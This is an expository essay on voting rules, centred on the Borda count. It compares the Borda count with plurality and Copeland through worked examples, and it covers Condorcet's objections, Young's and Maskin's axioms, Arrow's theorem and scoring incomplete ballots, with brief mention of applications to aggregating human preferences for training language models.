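# Aggregating Ranked Preferences with Voting Rules such as the Borda Count

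## Rankings, majorities and voting rules

The Borda count is a voting rule for groups whose members rank several options from best to worst. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option below it, and the option with the most points wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and engineer, although Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, traces it to the fifteenth-century writings of Nicholas of Cusa. It is one of many rules for turning rankings into a single decision, and these rules can produce different results from the same rankings.

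Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Elections are its oldest subject, but the mathematics applies equally when the options are policies, answers to a moral dilemma, or two replies that a computer has written to the same question. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that developers train on people's comparisons of outputs. When those people disagree, whatever method the training uses to settle the disagreement is in effect a voting rule.

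### Ballots and profiles

Social choice theorists call the options alternatives. A ranking puts all of them in order. It must be complete, meaning that for any two alternatives the voter places one above the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that a voter who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. The standard treatment allows no ties on a ballot, so three alternatives have six possible rankings, and ten have 3,628,800.

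A ranking records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, so someone who barely prefers a to b can submit the same ballot as someone who would be appalled by b. The ballot also doesn't show whether the voter is sincere, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains that much of the theory assumes that voters are.

A profile is the collection of all voters' rankings, one per voter. Usually it does not matter who cast which ballot, so it is enough to use an anonymous profile, which records only the share of voters who hold each ranking. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that the share of voters with a given ranking is also the probability that a randomly chosen voter has it. The shares can therefore come from a statistical model of the voters instead of a count of ballots.

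Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use a profile small enough to work through by hand. Five people rank three colours. With letters in place of the colours, the ballots are these:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | b | a | c |

The corresponding anonymous profile assigns 40 percent to the ranking a, c, b; 60 percent to b, a, c; and zero to the other four possible rankings.

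### Head-to-head majorities

A head-to-head comparison counts how many voters rank each of two alternatives above the other, regardless of where they rank the others. The alternative that more voters prefer wins by majority. Each cell in the table gives the number of voters who prefer the alternative on the left to the one at the top.

| | over a | over b | over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 2 | 5 |
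| b | 3 | – | 3 |
| c | 0 | 2 | – |

So b beats a by 3 to 2, b beats c by 3 to 2, and a beats c by 5 to 0.

A Condorcet winner, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet, is an alternative that beats each of the others head to head. Here, b is the Condorcet winner. A profile can have at most one, since two would each have to beat the other. A Condorcet loser is an alternative that loses to each of the others, as c does.

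Another, simpler reason to choose b in this profile is that three of the five voters rank it first. A majority's first choice is always a Condorcet winner, but an alternative can win every pairwise comparison even if few voters rank it first.

### Three rules, five voters

A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners, or a collective ranking. Plurality, the Copeland rule and the Borda count all give each alternative a score, but they differ in what earns an alternative points.

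Plurality counts first places. Three voters put b first, two put a first and nobody puts c first, so b wins.

The Copeland rule counts head-to-head victories. In the comparison table b has two, a has one (over c) and c has none, so b wins again. Zwicker (2016), in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, subtracts defeats from victories, while Halpern and colleagues count victories alone. The two versions always rank the candidates identically when no head-to-head comparison is tied, and ties are impossible with an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots. The versions can differ when there are tied comparisons. If a beats b, b beats c, and c ties with a, then a and b are level on victories alone, but a ranks higher when defeats are subtracted because b has one defeat and a has none.

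In a Borda count with three alternatives, each ballot gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last.

- a gets two points from each of two voters and one point from each of the other three: 4 + 3 = 7.
- b gets two points from each of three voters and nothing from the other two: 6.
- c gets one point from each of two voters and nothing from the other three: 2.

Five ballots at three points each make fifteen, which is the sum of the three scores. The winner is a.

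| | First places (plurality) | Victories (Copeland) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same five ballots make b the winner under plurality and the Copeland rule but a the winner under the Borda count, so the result depends on the rule as well as the votes. The rules differ in how much of each ballot they use. Plurality uses only the first choices. The Copeland rule counts b's two pairwise wins but not the margins, so it does not matter that both wins were close or that a beat c unanimously. The Borda count also uses the lower places, where two voters put b last and nobody puts a last.

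Plurality and Copeland agree in this case because b has an outright majority of first places. Without one, they can disagree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four alternatives, here with the letters p, q, r and s:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | p, q, r, s |
| 5 | p, r, q, s |
| 7 | q, s, r, p |
| 6 | r, q, s, p |

Under plurality, p wins with eight first places, against seven for q and six for r, even though the other thirteen voters put p last. Under Copeland, r wins because it beats p by 13 to 8, q by 11 to 10 and s by 14 to 7, which also makes it the Condorcet winner. Under the Borda count, q wins with 44 points, against 38 for r, 24 for p and 20 for s. Borda and Condorcet already disagreed about whether q or r should win in such cases, and the question remains open.

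### One winner or a whole order

Some decisions need only a winner, while others need a full ranking of the alternatives. A social choice function returns the winner or tied winners, and a social welfare function returns a collective ranking. Rules based on scores can be used for either purpose, since the scores put all the alternatives in order. In the five-voter profile, plurality and Copeland give the order b, a, c, and the Borda count gives a, b, c.

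Grossi describes how to convert between rankings and winners. The winner of a ranking is the alternative at the top. A rule that picks winners can also rank the alternatives in order of removal if one removes the winner from every ballot, applies the rule to those left, and repeats until none remain. For the five voters, this gives the same order as before, a, b, c, because a is the Borda winner and b beats c by 3 to 2 once a is removed.

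For the 21 voters, removing each winner and recounting changes the Borda order. Their original scores give the order q, r, p, s. Without q, r has 27 points, s has 20 and p has 16. Without r as well, s beats p by 13 to 8, so the order becomes q, r, s, p. The change occurs because p loses the eight points it had from its comparison with q, while s had none from that comparison. Both orders can fairly be called the Borda ranking, and they have the same winner but differ on who comes last. "The Borda result" is therefore somewhat ambiguous until someone specifies the output and how to compute it, though it usually means the order of the original scores.

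### Majorities that run in a circle

A Condorcet winner need not exist. Take three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox. Every voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

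All three rules return a three-way tie here because each alternative has one first place, one victory and three Borda points. But a cycle does not always produce a tie under every rule. In an example from Zwicker, 102 voters rank a, b, c; 101 rank b, c, a; 100 rank c, a, b; and one ranks c, b, a. The majorities again form a cycle, and Copeland again leaves all three tied. Plurality picks a by a single vote. The Borda count picks b, because b's margin of victory over c (102 votes) is slightly larger than its margin of defeat by a (100 votes).

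The majorities in the circle can also be far larger than 2 to 1. Suppose ten voters rank ten alternatives, and each ballot after the first is the previous one with its bottom alternative moved to the top. Whichever alternative wins, nine of the ten voters will prefer the same other alternative to it.

How often real rankings have a Condorcet winner depends a good deal on what is being ranked. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86 percent of a large mixed collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. The share was around 96 percent in the group of datasets where voters nearly agreed on a single ranking, and 37 percent in the city rankings alone.

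Some of the shortfall comes from ties rather than cycles. In another 8 percent of the whole collection, and 28 percent of the city rankings, some alternative never lost a comparison but tied at least one. In the remaining rankings, about 6 percent overall and about a third of the city rankings, every alternative lost to some other, which can only happen if there is a cycle. Cycles are therefore uncommon in the collection as a whole, but how often they occur in one kind of ranking is probably a poor guide to how often they occur in another.

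The split between b and a in the five-voter profile is also not typical. When a Condorcet winner existed in that mixed collection, every rule tested chose it at least 88 percent of the time overall. The Borda count did worst on Formula 1 data, where it still chose the Condorcet winner 77 percent of the time.

### Four basic properties

Theorists compare rules by the general properties they have, and four come up constantly.

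- **Anonymity:** if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if two alternatives trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result and nothing else changes.
- **Monotonicity:** if some voters move a winning alternative up and change nothing else, it still wins, and no alternative that was losing joins it as a winner.
- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks the same alternative first, that alternative is the only winner.

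An anonymous rule treats all voters equally, and a neutral rule treats all alternatives equally. Together, these requirements make some ties unavoidable. In the three-voter cycle, renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a produces the same three ballots, cast by different voters. An anonymous rule must therefore return the same winners, while a neutral rule must rename the winners along with the ballots. The only set of winners that the renaming leaves unchanged is all three alternatives. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore work with rules that return sets of winners. Anyone who needs a single winner has to break the tie some other way. A fixed order of the alternatives violates neutrality, a casting vote violates anonymity, and a lottery introduces chance.

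Plurality with runoff is not monotonic. Under this rule, the two alternatives with the most first places go through to a second round, and the majority decides between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters: six rank a, b, c; five rank c, a, b; four rank b, c, a; and two rank b, a, c. Alternatives a and b have six first places each and c has five, so c is eliminated and a beats b by 11 to 6. If the two voters who rank b, a, c move a to the top, a has eight first places, c has five and b has four. Then b is eliminated and a loses to c by 9 to 8, even though the only change was that two voters ranked a higher.

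Plurality, Copeland and the Borda count have all four properties. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only anonymous, neutral and monotonic rule that always returns a single winner. With three alternatives, more than one rule has all four properties, and for the five voters, some of these rules choose a and others choose b.

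## How the Borda count works and the case for it

In a Borda count with m alternatives, a ballot gives m − j points to the alternative in position j. Borda gave one point for last place instead of none, which does not affect the ranking when every ballot is complete. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, points out that any scale with equal steps puts the alternatives in the same order.

### Points, average ranks and head-to-head votes

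Two other calculations give the same order as the Borda points for the five-voter profile (two ballots ranking a, c, b and three ranking b, a, c).

| | Points | Average rank | Head-to-head votes won | Share of the largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 1.6 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0.7 |
| b | 6 | 1.8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0.6 |
| c | 2 | 2.6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.2 |

The candidate with the best average rank always has the highest Borda score, because each ballot awards a candidate m minus its position. With n voters, a candidate's total is n times the difference between m and its average position, so a gets 5 × (3 − 1.6) = 7.

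The head-to-head column adds up each alternative's row in the table of pairwise votes. To see why it must match the points, take a ballot with x in position j. It has m − j alternatives below x, so this voter would vote for x in exactly m − j head-to-head comparisons. The points on the ballot and the votes in the comparisons are therefore the same number. In symbols, if N(x, y) is the number of voters who rank x above y, then

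Borda score of x = sum of N(x, y) over all rivals y.

An alternative can collect at most n(m − 1) such votes. Dividing x's Borda score by that maximum gives the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers x to a randomly drawn rival. Machine learning usually uses this form of the score. Computing it requires only the share of voters with each ranking in an anonymous profile, and one can estimate it from pairwise comparisons without collecting full rankings.

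These probabilities always average one half across the alternatives. A Condorcet loser gets less than half the votes against every rival, so its average is below one half and it cannot win. Doi and Nakamura (2026) cite this as an advantage over plurality, which can elect a Condorcet loser. Likewise, a Condorcet winner always scores above one half, so it can't come last, though it may not come first.

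### From Nicholas of Cusa to Condorcet

Nicholas of Cusa, a German philosopher and churchman, proposed the method in the 1430s for electing the Holy Roman Emperor. Borda presented it to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, in a paper that began with a complaint about plurality. The English translation, *Mathematical derivation of an election system* (1953), has him imagining a candidate whom only eight electors prefer to a rival, but who still gets the most votes in an ordinary election. Young gives a full profile of this kind for 21 voters, here with the letters u, v and w:

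| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, u |
| 7 | u, w, v |
| 6 | w, v, u |
| 1 | u, v, w |

Plurality ranks the candidates u, v, w, with eight, seven and six first places. The Borda count reverses this order, giving 26 points to w, 21 to v and 16 to u. Thirteen voters rank u last, while only one ranks w last.

Condorcet would have agreed about w, which beats both rivals by 13 to 8. His quarrel with Borda was over a different profile. The Academy published Borda's paper in 1784, and a year later Condorcet attacked the method in his own treatise on voting, without naming its inventor. His example has 81 voters and three candidates:

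| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Paul wins the Borda count with 109 points to Peter's 101 and Jack's 33. But head to head, Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. Condorcet attributed this discrepancy to the Borda count letting opinions about Jack affect the choice between Peter and Paul, and anyone who defends the rule has to explain why those opinions should matter.

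One explanation is that Jack's position carries information about how strongly voters feel. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who described the Borda count as a rough way to weight preferences by the number of options in between. Ten of the 40 voters who prefer Paul to Peter rank Jack between them, so each gives Paul two points more than Peter. Only one of the 41 voters who prefer Peter ranks Jack in between. The remaining voters on each side contribute a one-point gap, so the gaps total 50 points for Paul and 42 for Peter, which gives Paul his eight-point lead.

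The argument assumes that strength of preference should count and that the number of intervening alternatives measures it. The second assumption is weak with three alternatives, because a voter can be nearly indifferent among all of them and still create a two-point gap between first and last. Dummett thought the measure became less crude as the list grew longer, which seems right if the list covers the possibilities fairly evenly.

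### Young's four axioms

Another defence of the Borda count shows that it is the only voting rule that meets certain general conditions. Young proved the best-known theorem of this type in 1974. *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2022) extends it to other kinds of ballot. Young's theorem covers rules that return a set of winners and uses four axioms.

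Neutrality, the equal treatment of all alternatives, is already familiar: plurality, the Copeland rule and the Borda count all have it.

Faithfulness requires that if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice is the only winner. All three rules also satisfy this condition.

Cancellation requires all the alternatives to tie whenever every head-to-head comparison is an exact tie. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, so each pair splits one to one. The Borda count gives each alternative two points and Copeland gives none a victory, so all three tie under both rules. Plurality violates cancellation because a and c get one first place each and b gets none, so b loses.

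Consistency requires that if two separate groups vote by the same rule and share at least one winner, the winners when the groups merge are exactly the alternatives that won in both. The Borda count is consistent because scores add. An alternative with the top score in each group has the top total, and any alternative that fell short in either group has a lower total. Plurality is consistent for the same reason.

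Copeland fails consistency, as ballots from the previous section show. In the five-voter profile, b is the Copeland winner. A second group has six voters, two with each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. This is the majority cycle doubled, so all three alternatives tie. Since b is the only alternative that wins in both groups, consistency requires b to win among all eleven voters. But a now beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4, so Copeland elects a.

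| | Neutrality | Faithfulness | Cancellation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Borda count | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The eleven ballots show that Copeland and every other anonymous, neutral rule that always elects a Condorcet winner are inconsistent. Such a rule must declare a three-way tie in the cycle because it is anonymous and neutral. It must also choose b for the five voters and a for all eleven because it always elects a Condorcet winner.

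Bubboloni and Gori show that neutrality, consistency and cancellation alone leave only three possible rules: the Borda count, the reversed Borda count (which elects the lowest score), and the rule that always declares a tie among all candidates. Faithfulness is needed only to rule out the last two, which are absurd. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein obtain a similar result for full collective rankings, with monotonicity in place of faithfulness. They do not require voters' preferences to be transitive.

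A supporter of Condorcet should therefore resist the consistency axiom, and has reasonable grounds to do so. The six voters in the cycle tie as a group, but four of them prefer a to b and only two prefer b to a. The other five favor b by 3 to 2, so a beats b by 6 to 5 when the groups are combined. The axiom also seems less decisive when the output is a whole ranking. Young requires only that if two groups arrive at the same collective ranking, the merged group does too. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots, meets that condition and always puts a Condorcet winner first.

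### Ballots that cancel out

Donald Saari, a mathematician and probably the Borda count's most energetic defender, relies on the idea that some groups of ballots amount to a tie and should have no effect on the result. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, one can pair off 40 from each side and let the remaining five decide. Risse sets out how Saari extends this to longer ballots:

1. A ranking and its exact reverse cancel, because the two voters disagree about every pair.
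2. A full cycle of rankings, such as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, cancels too, because each alternative appears once in each position.
3. Removing ballots that cancel should not change the result.

All rules that give fixed points for each position satisfy the requirement about cycles, but with three alternatives, the Borda count is the only one that also satisfies the requirement about reversed rankings. Rules based on majority comparisons are unaffected by reversed rankings, but cycles can change their results.

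Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, represents every three-alternative profile as six numbers, one for each ranking, and splits it into four parts. One part produces complete ties under every method. In the "basic" part, all positional rules and head-to-head comparisons agree. A "reversal" part accounts for every disagreement between positional rules, and a "Condorcet" part, made of cycles, accounts for every disagreement between the Borda count and pairwise majorities. The Borda result depends only on the basic part.

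Condorcet's own example, which has 81 ballots, shows the effect of this method. The ballots include ten copies of the cycle formed by the three rankings Peter, Paul, Jack; Paul, Jack, Peter; and Jack, Peter, Paul. They also include one copy of the reverse cycle. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 48, of which 28 read Paul, Peter, Jack and 20 read Peter, Paul, Jack. Paul now wins by every method, including Condorcet's. Saari concludes that the example supports Borda and that the Condorcet winner is a suspect standard.

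The same separation is possible when there are no whole cycles to remove. In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker borrows the method from the analysis of electrical circuits, treating net votes as current flowing between alternatives. In the five-voter profile, subtracting the head-to-head votes against each alternative from the votes for it gives 4 for a, 2 for b and −6 for c. The difference between two alternatives' totals, divided by the number of alternatives, is the part of their head-to-head margin that the Borda scores account for, and the rest is cyclic.

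| Contest | Actual margin | Part from Borda scores | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | −1 | 2/3 | −5/3 |
| b over c | 1 | 8/3 | −5/3 |
| c over a | −5 | −10/3 | −5/3 |

Without the circular part, a would lead b by two thirds of a vote instead of losing by one.

The dispute is over the premise about cycles, not the mathematics. Risse objects that removing a cycle is neutral between positions but not between pairs. In the Peter and Paul example, the 33 removed ballots include 21 votes for Peter over Paul and only 12 for Paul over Peter, so Peter's 41 to 40 lead becomes a 28 to 20 lead for Paul. Anyone who thinks the contest between two candidates should depend on votes between those two has no reason to accept the removal. Both camps can agree to cancel two reversed rankings, because this removes one vote from each side of every pair.

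Saari replies that pairwise voting ignores the information that each voter has a transitive ranking. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because the Borda score can itself be computed from the pairwise table. The premise about cycles also follows from Young's axiom of consistency if a cycle on its own counts as a tie. Both arguments for Borda therefore depend on whether a group that is tied overall may still affect the outcome between two alternatives. Risse thinks that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, and he appears to be right about this.

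### Votes as noisy reports of a true order

Condorcet also judged voting rules by how likely they are to find the correct answer. Suppose the alternatives have a true order of merit, and each voter, independently of the others, judges any given pair correctly with probability p, which is above one half. With two alternatives, the majority's choice is more likely to be correct. In Young's example, 100 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if it is wrong.

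With more alternatives, one can calculate how probable the ballots would be under each possible true order. Every pairwise vote that agrees with the order contributes a factor of p, and every vote that disagrees contributes 1 − p. The most probable order is thus the one with the most votes in agreement, which is the Kemeny ranking. For the five-voter profile the counts, out of 15, are:

| Possible true order | Votes in agreement |
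|---|---|
| b, a, c | 11 |
| a, b, c | 10 |
| a, c, b | 9 |
| b, c, a | 6 |
| c, b, a | 5 |
| c, a, b | 4 |

The most likely order has b on top, but b is not necessarily the alternative most likely to be best. The two orders that put a first have 10 and 9 votes in agreement, and the two that put b first have 11 and 6. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.55, a has about a 44 percent chance of being best and b about 40 percent. If p is 0.7, b leads by 62 percent to 37. b overtakes a at a p of about 0.59. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, therefore corrected Condorcet's belief that a majority winner is always the most likely to be best.

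Procaccia, Reddi and Shah prove this result in general in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*. They show that when p is close enough to one half, the alternative most likely to be best is always a Borda winner. When voters are barely better than chance, each disagreeing vote lowers an order's probability by nearly the same small proportion, so one can count votes. The probability that a is best is the sum of the probabilities of all the orders with a on top. In half of those orders, any given alternative other than a ranks above any other, and in half it ranks below, so the votes between them don't affect the comparison. Only the votes between a and its rivals matter, and the number that favor a is its Borda score. The theorem covers only very noisy votes, but in their experiments, methods derived from it also did better than the other methods tested at more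 realistic noise levels.

This argument supports the Borda count, but it depends heavily on the kind of errors voters make. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, recall an earlier result that every positional scoring rule, including plurality, is the best estimator under some model of independent and identical noise. They also question the assumption of identical noise, since some voters know more than others. If the aim is to find the truth, this can be a reason to give votes unequal weight. Young calculates that someone who is right 90 percent of the time should have about 5.4 times the voting weight of someone who is right 60 percent.

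Some moral disagreement may be noise of this kind. Two people who both want less crime can disagree about whether longer sentences would reduce it, and one of them is mistaken. But people who agree on all the consequences can still disagree about whether a punishment is just. Young treats differences in values as a separate problem, where the aim is a fair compromise, and Pitis and Zhang make the same distinction between collective estimation and collective compromise.

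Even if there are moral truths, the theorem applies to the second kind of disagreement only if voters are right more often than wrong about each pair and their errors are independent. Nobody can check voters' record on moral questions as one can check a central banker's forecasts. Independence seems unlikely because people take many of their moral views from the same religion, family or culture, and a thousand people who share a mistake provide little more evidence than one. On moral questions, the noisy-vote argument therefore probably gives the Borda count much less support than the axioms do.

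### Ties and incomplete ballots

All of this assumes complete rankings without ties, but voters often list a few favourites and stop. There are several ways to score such a ballot. Suppose there are four alternatives and a voter ranks a first, b second and nothing else.

| Method | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for unlisted | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaged | 3 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| Modified | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

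Averaging splits the remaining points equally among the unlisted alternatives. It also works for ties anywhere on a ballot, with the two alternatives in each tied pair getting half a point each. The modified count gives one point to the lowest alternative that the voter lists, two to the next, and so on, so voters who list fewer alternatives give fewer points.

The choice can decide the winner. Suppose that in the five-voter profile, the three voters who ranked b, a, c list only b, while the other two still submit a, c, b.

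| Method | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ballots | 7 | 6 | 2 | a |
| Zero for unlisted | 4 | 6 | 2 | b |
| Averaged | 5½ | 6 | 3½ | b |
| Modified | 6 | 5 | 4 | a |

Under two of the methods, b's supporters gain by concealing their second choice, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If unlisted alternatives get zero points, a short ballot increases b's lead over a from one point to two. Averaging increases it to one and a half. The modified count removes this advantage because a voter who lists only one alternative gives it only one point. This encourages voters to rank every alternative, even those about which they have no opinion.

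Bubboloni and Gori give averaging a more principled basis. They score each alternative by the head-to-head votes for it minus the votes against it, counting a tie as neither. On complete rankings this gives the ordinary Borda order, and on ballots that list only the top few it gives the averaged one. If voters divide the alternatives into acceptable and unacceptable, the same formula produces approval voting, where the alternative acceptable to the most people wins. If each voter names a single favourite and leaves the rest tied, it produces plurality. Young's axioms carry over to these kinds of ballot, so plurality is the Borda count applied to ballots that report only a first choice.

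How to score omitted alternatives depends on why voters left them out. Zero points are appropriate if voters dislike them, and averaging is appropriate if voters are indifferent. If voters have never considered them, neither is quite right. One can then count only the comparisons voters actually made and calculate the share of its comparisons that each alternative wins. But unless the comparisons are drawn at random, an alternative that voters compared mostly with weak rivals will look better than one they compared mostly with strong rivals.

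## Objections to the Borda count and the rival rules

### A majority's first choice can lose

In the five-voter profile (two ballots ranking a, c, b and three ranking b, a, c), the Borda count elects a by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five voters rank b first and would elect it in a simple majority vote. Many people consider this reason enough to reject the rule.

The losing majority can be much larger than three fifths. Suppose a share s of the voters rank b first and a second, and the rest rank a first and b last. With m alternatives, b averages s(m − 1) points per ballot and a averages (1 − s)(m − 1) + s(m − 2). So a wins whenever s is below (m − 1)/m, which is two thirds for three alternatives and 90 percent for ten.

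Defenders of the rule answer that a is nobody's last choice. Electing b would give two voters the result they like least, while electing a would give the other three a result only one place lower on their ballots. If those three are nearly indifferent between a and b, and the other two can't stand b, majority rule does a lot of harm for little benefit. But the ballots are also consistent with the three caring a great deal and the two hardly at all. The reply is therefore better as a case for compromise than as a claim about who gains more, and it gets weaker as the number of alternatives grows. With ten alternatives, 89 percent of voters might have to give up their first choice so that the other 11 percent avoid their last.

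A different points scale would not remove the problem. In Condorcet's example of Peter and Paul, Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 and 39, so any scale that gives more points for first place than for second elects Paul, although Peter is the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a general result by Peter Fishburn that, for any number m ≥ 3 of alternatives, there is a profile in which every such scale puts at least m − 2 of them ahead of the Condorcet winner.

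Guaranteeing victory to Condorcet winners has a drawback too. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more alternatives, every rule that does so is subject to the no-show paradox, in which voters in some profiles get a result they prefer by not voting. This can't happen under the Borda count, because a ballot always adds more points to an alternative than to any alternative ranked below it.

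### Irrelevant alternatives and Arrow's theorem

If c drops out, b beats a by 3 votes to 2. No voter has changed their ranking of a and b, and c could not have won, since all five voters prefer a to it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring a different rule, maximal lotteries.

The American economist Kenneth Arrow stated a slightly different requirement, independence of irrelevant alternatives. It keeps the list of alternatives fixed and says that if every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of x and y must also be the same in both. The Borda count fails this requirement too. If the two voters who rank a, c, b switch to a, b, c, then b rises to 8 points while a stays at 7. Arrow illustrated his condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, which is a case of deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's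 *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a long dispute over whether he confused the two requirements.

Arrow's theorem, from 1951, says that with three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no method of combining individual rankings satisfies all five of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
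- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Nondictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as above.

A case with three voters shows why the conditions clash. The argument is simplest if we replace nondictatorship with the stronger requirements of anonymity and neutrality. Together with independence, these imply that the group's ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how many voters prefer each one, and that the same rule applies to every pair.

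In the familiar cycle a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b, every majority is 2 to 1. The collective preference is a cycle whether 2-to-1 majorities win or lose, so they must produce ties. If the ballots are instead a, b, c; b, a, c; and a, c, b, then a leads b by 2 to 1 and b leads c by 2 to 1. So a ties with b and b ties with c, which means a ties with c. But all three voters prefer a to c, so weak Pareto requires a to rank higher. Arrow's own proof is longer because it assumes only that there is no dictator.

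Every ranking rule therefore violates at least one of the conditions. Plurality, the Copeland rule and the Borda count violate independence. Head-to-head majority voting satisfies it, but sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Relaxing the ordering condition so that only strict preferences have to be transitive doesn't help much. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the rules this allows are oligarchies, in which each member of some group can veto any collective preference.

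The remaining option is to assume that some combinations of rankings will not occur. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, study the deletion version of independence alongside conditions such as anonymity and neutrality. Majority rule meets all of them if the rankings that voters might hold cannot form a Condorcet cycle, for example when voters judge candidates by their distance on a left-right line. Majority rule also meets the conditions wherever any other rule does. The Borda count needs much tighter limits. According to *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality and the Borda* (2024), it satisfies the deletion version only if no more than two alternatives are ever anyone's first choice.

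### Counting the alternatives in between

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it rules out any use of preference strength. His weaker version, modified independence, requires two profiles to produce the same social ranking of x and y only if each voter orders x and y the same way in both and ranks the same number of alternatives between them. When two voters switch from a, c, b to a, b, c, c is no longer between a and b, so the condition allows the social ranking of a and b to change. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) suggests "middle IIA" as a better name for the condition.

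To explain why c's position should matter, Maskin imagines an observer who has no information that distinguishes the alternatives. For this observer, any assignment of utilities to x, y and z is as likely as the same utilities in a different order. Suppose a voter ranks x first. If z is between x and y, the gap between x and y is the highest utility minus the lowest. If z is last, the gap is the highest minus the middle one, which is smaller on average. If the three utilities are drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 100, the highest, middle and lowest average 75, 50 and 25, so the expected gap is 50 points with z in between and 25 with z last. This two-to-one ratio matches the Borda count's, but other distributions give other ratios.

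Modified independence still excludes the familiar kind of spoiler. Maskin gives an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |

Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win. No voter ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich before or after the change, so this reversal violates modified independence. The Borda count ranks Kasich first in both cases.

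Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that works for all profiles and satisfies modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and three further conditions:

- Positive responsiveness: moving x up relative to y on some ballots never hurts x against y, and if voters who preferred y now prefer x, it breaks a tie in x's favour.
- Ranking consistency: if separate groups all arrive at the same collective ranking without ties, its top alternative also comes top when the groups merge.
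- Continuity: if x is at least level with y in a series of profiles, it is at least level in the profile that they approach.

Ranking consistency is much weaker than Young's consistency axiom. The Copeland rule satisfies it, so ranking consistency doesn't exclude Condorcet methods from the start. Modified independence does exclude them. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with four or more alternatives, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and weak Pareto leave only the Borda count, without any consistency condition. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with exactly three alternatives, some other rules also satisfy modified independence.

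To a believer in majority rule, modified independence can seem wrong. If three equal groups rank x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y, then equal treatment of voters and alternatives makes x and y tie. Now suppose the third group moves z from first place to last. That group ranks x directly above y both before and after the change, so modified independence keeps x and y tied, even though two thirds of the voters now rank x first. If that majority were slightly smaller, positive responsiveness would make y the winner. The majority objection has the same two-thirds threshold, so anyone who found it convincing has a good reason to reject modified independence.

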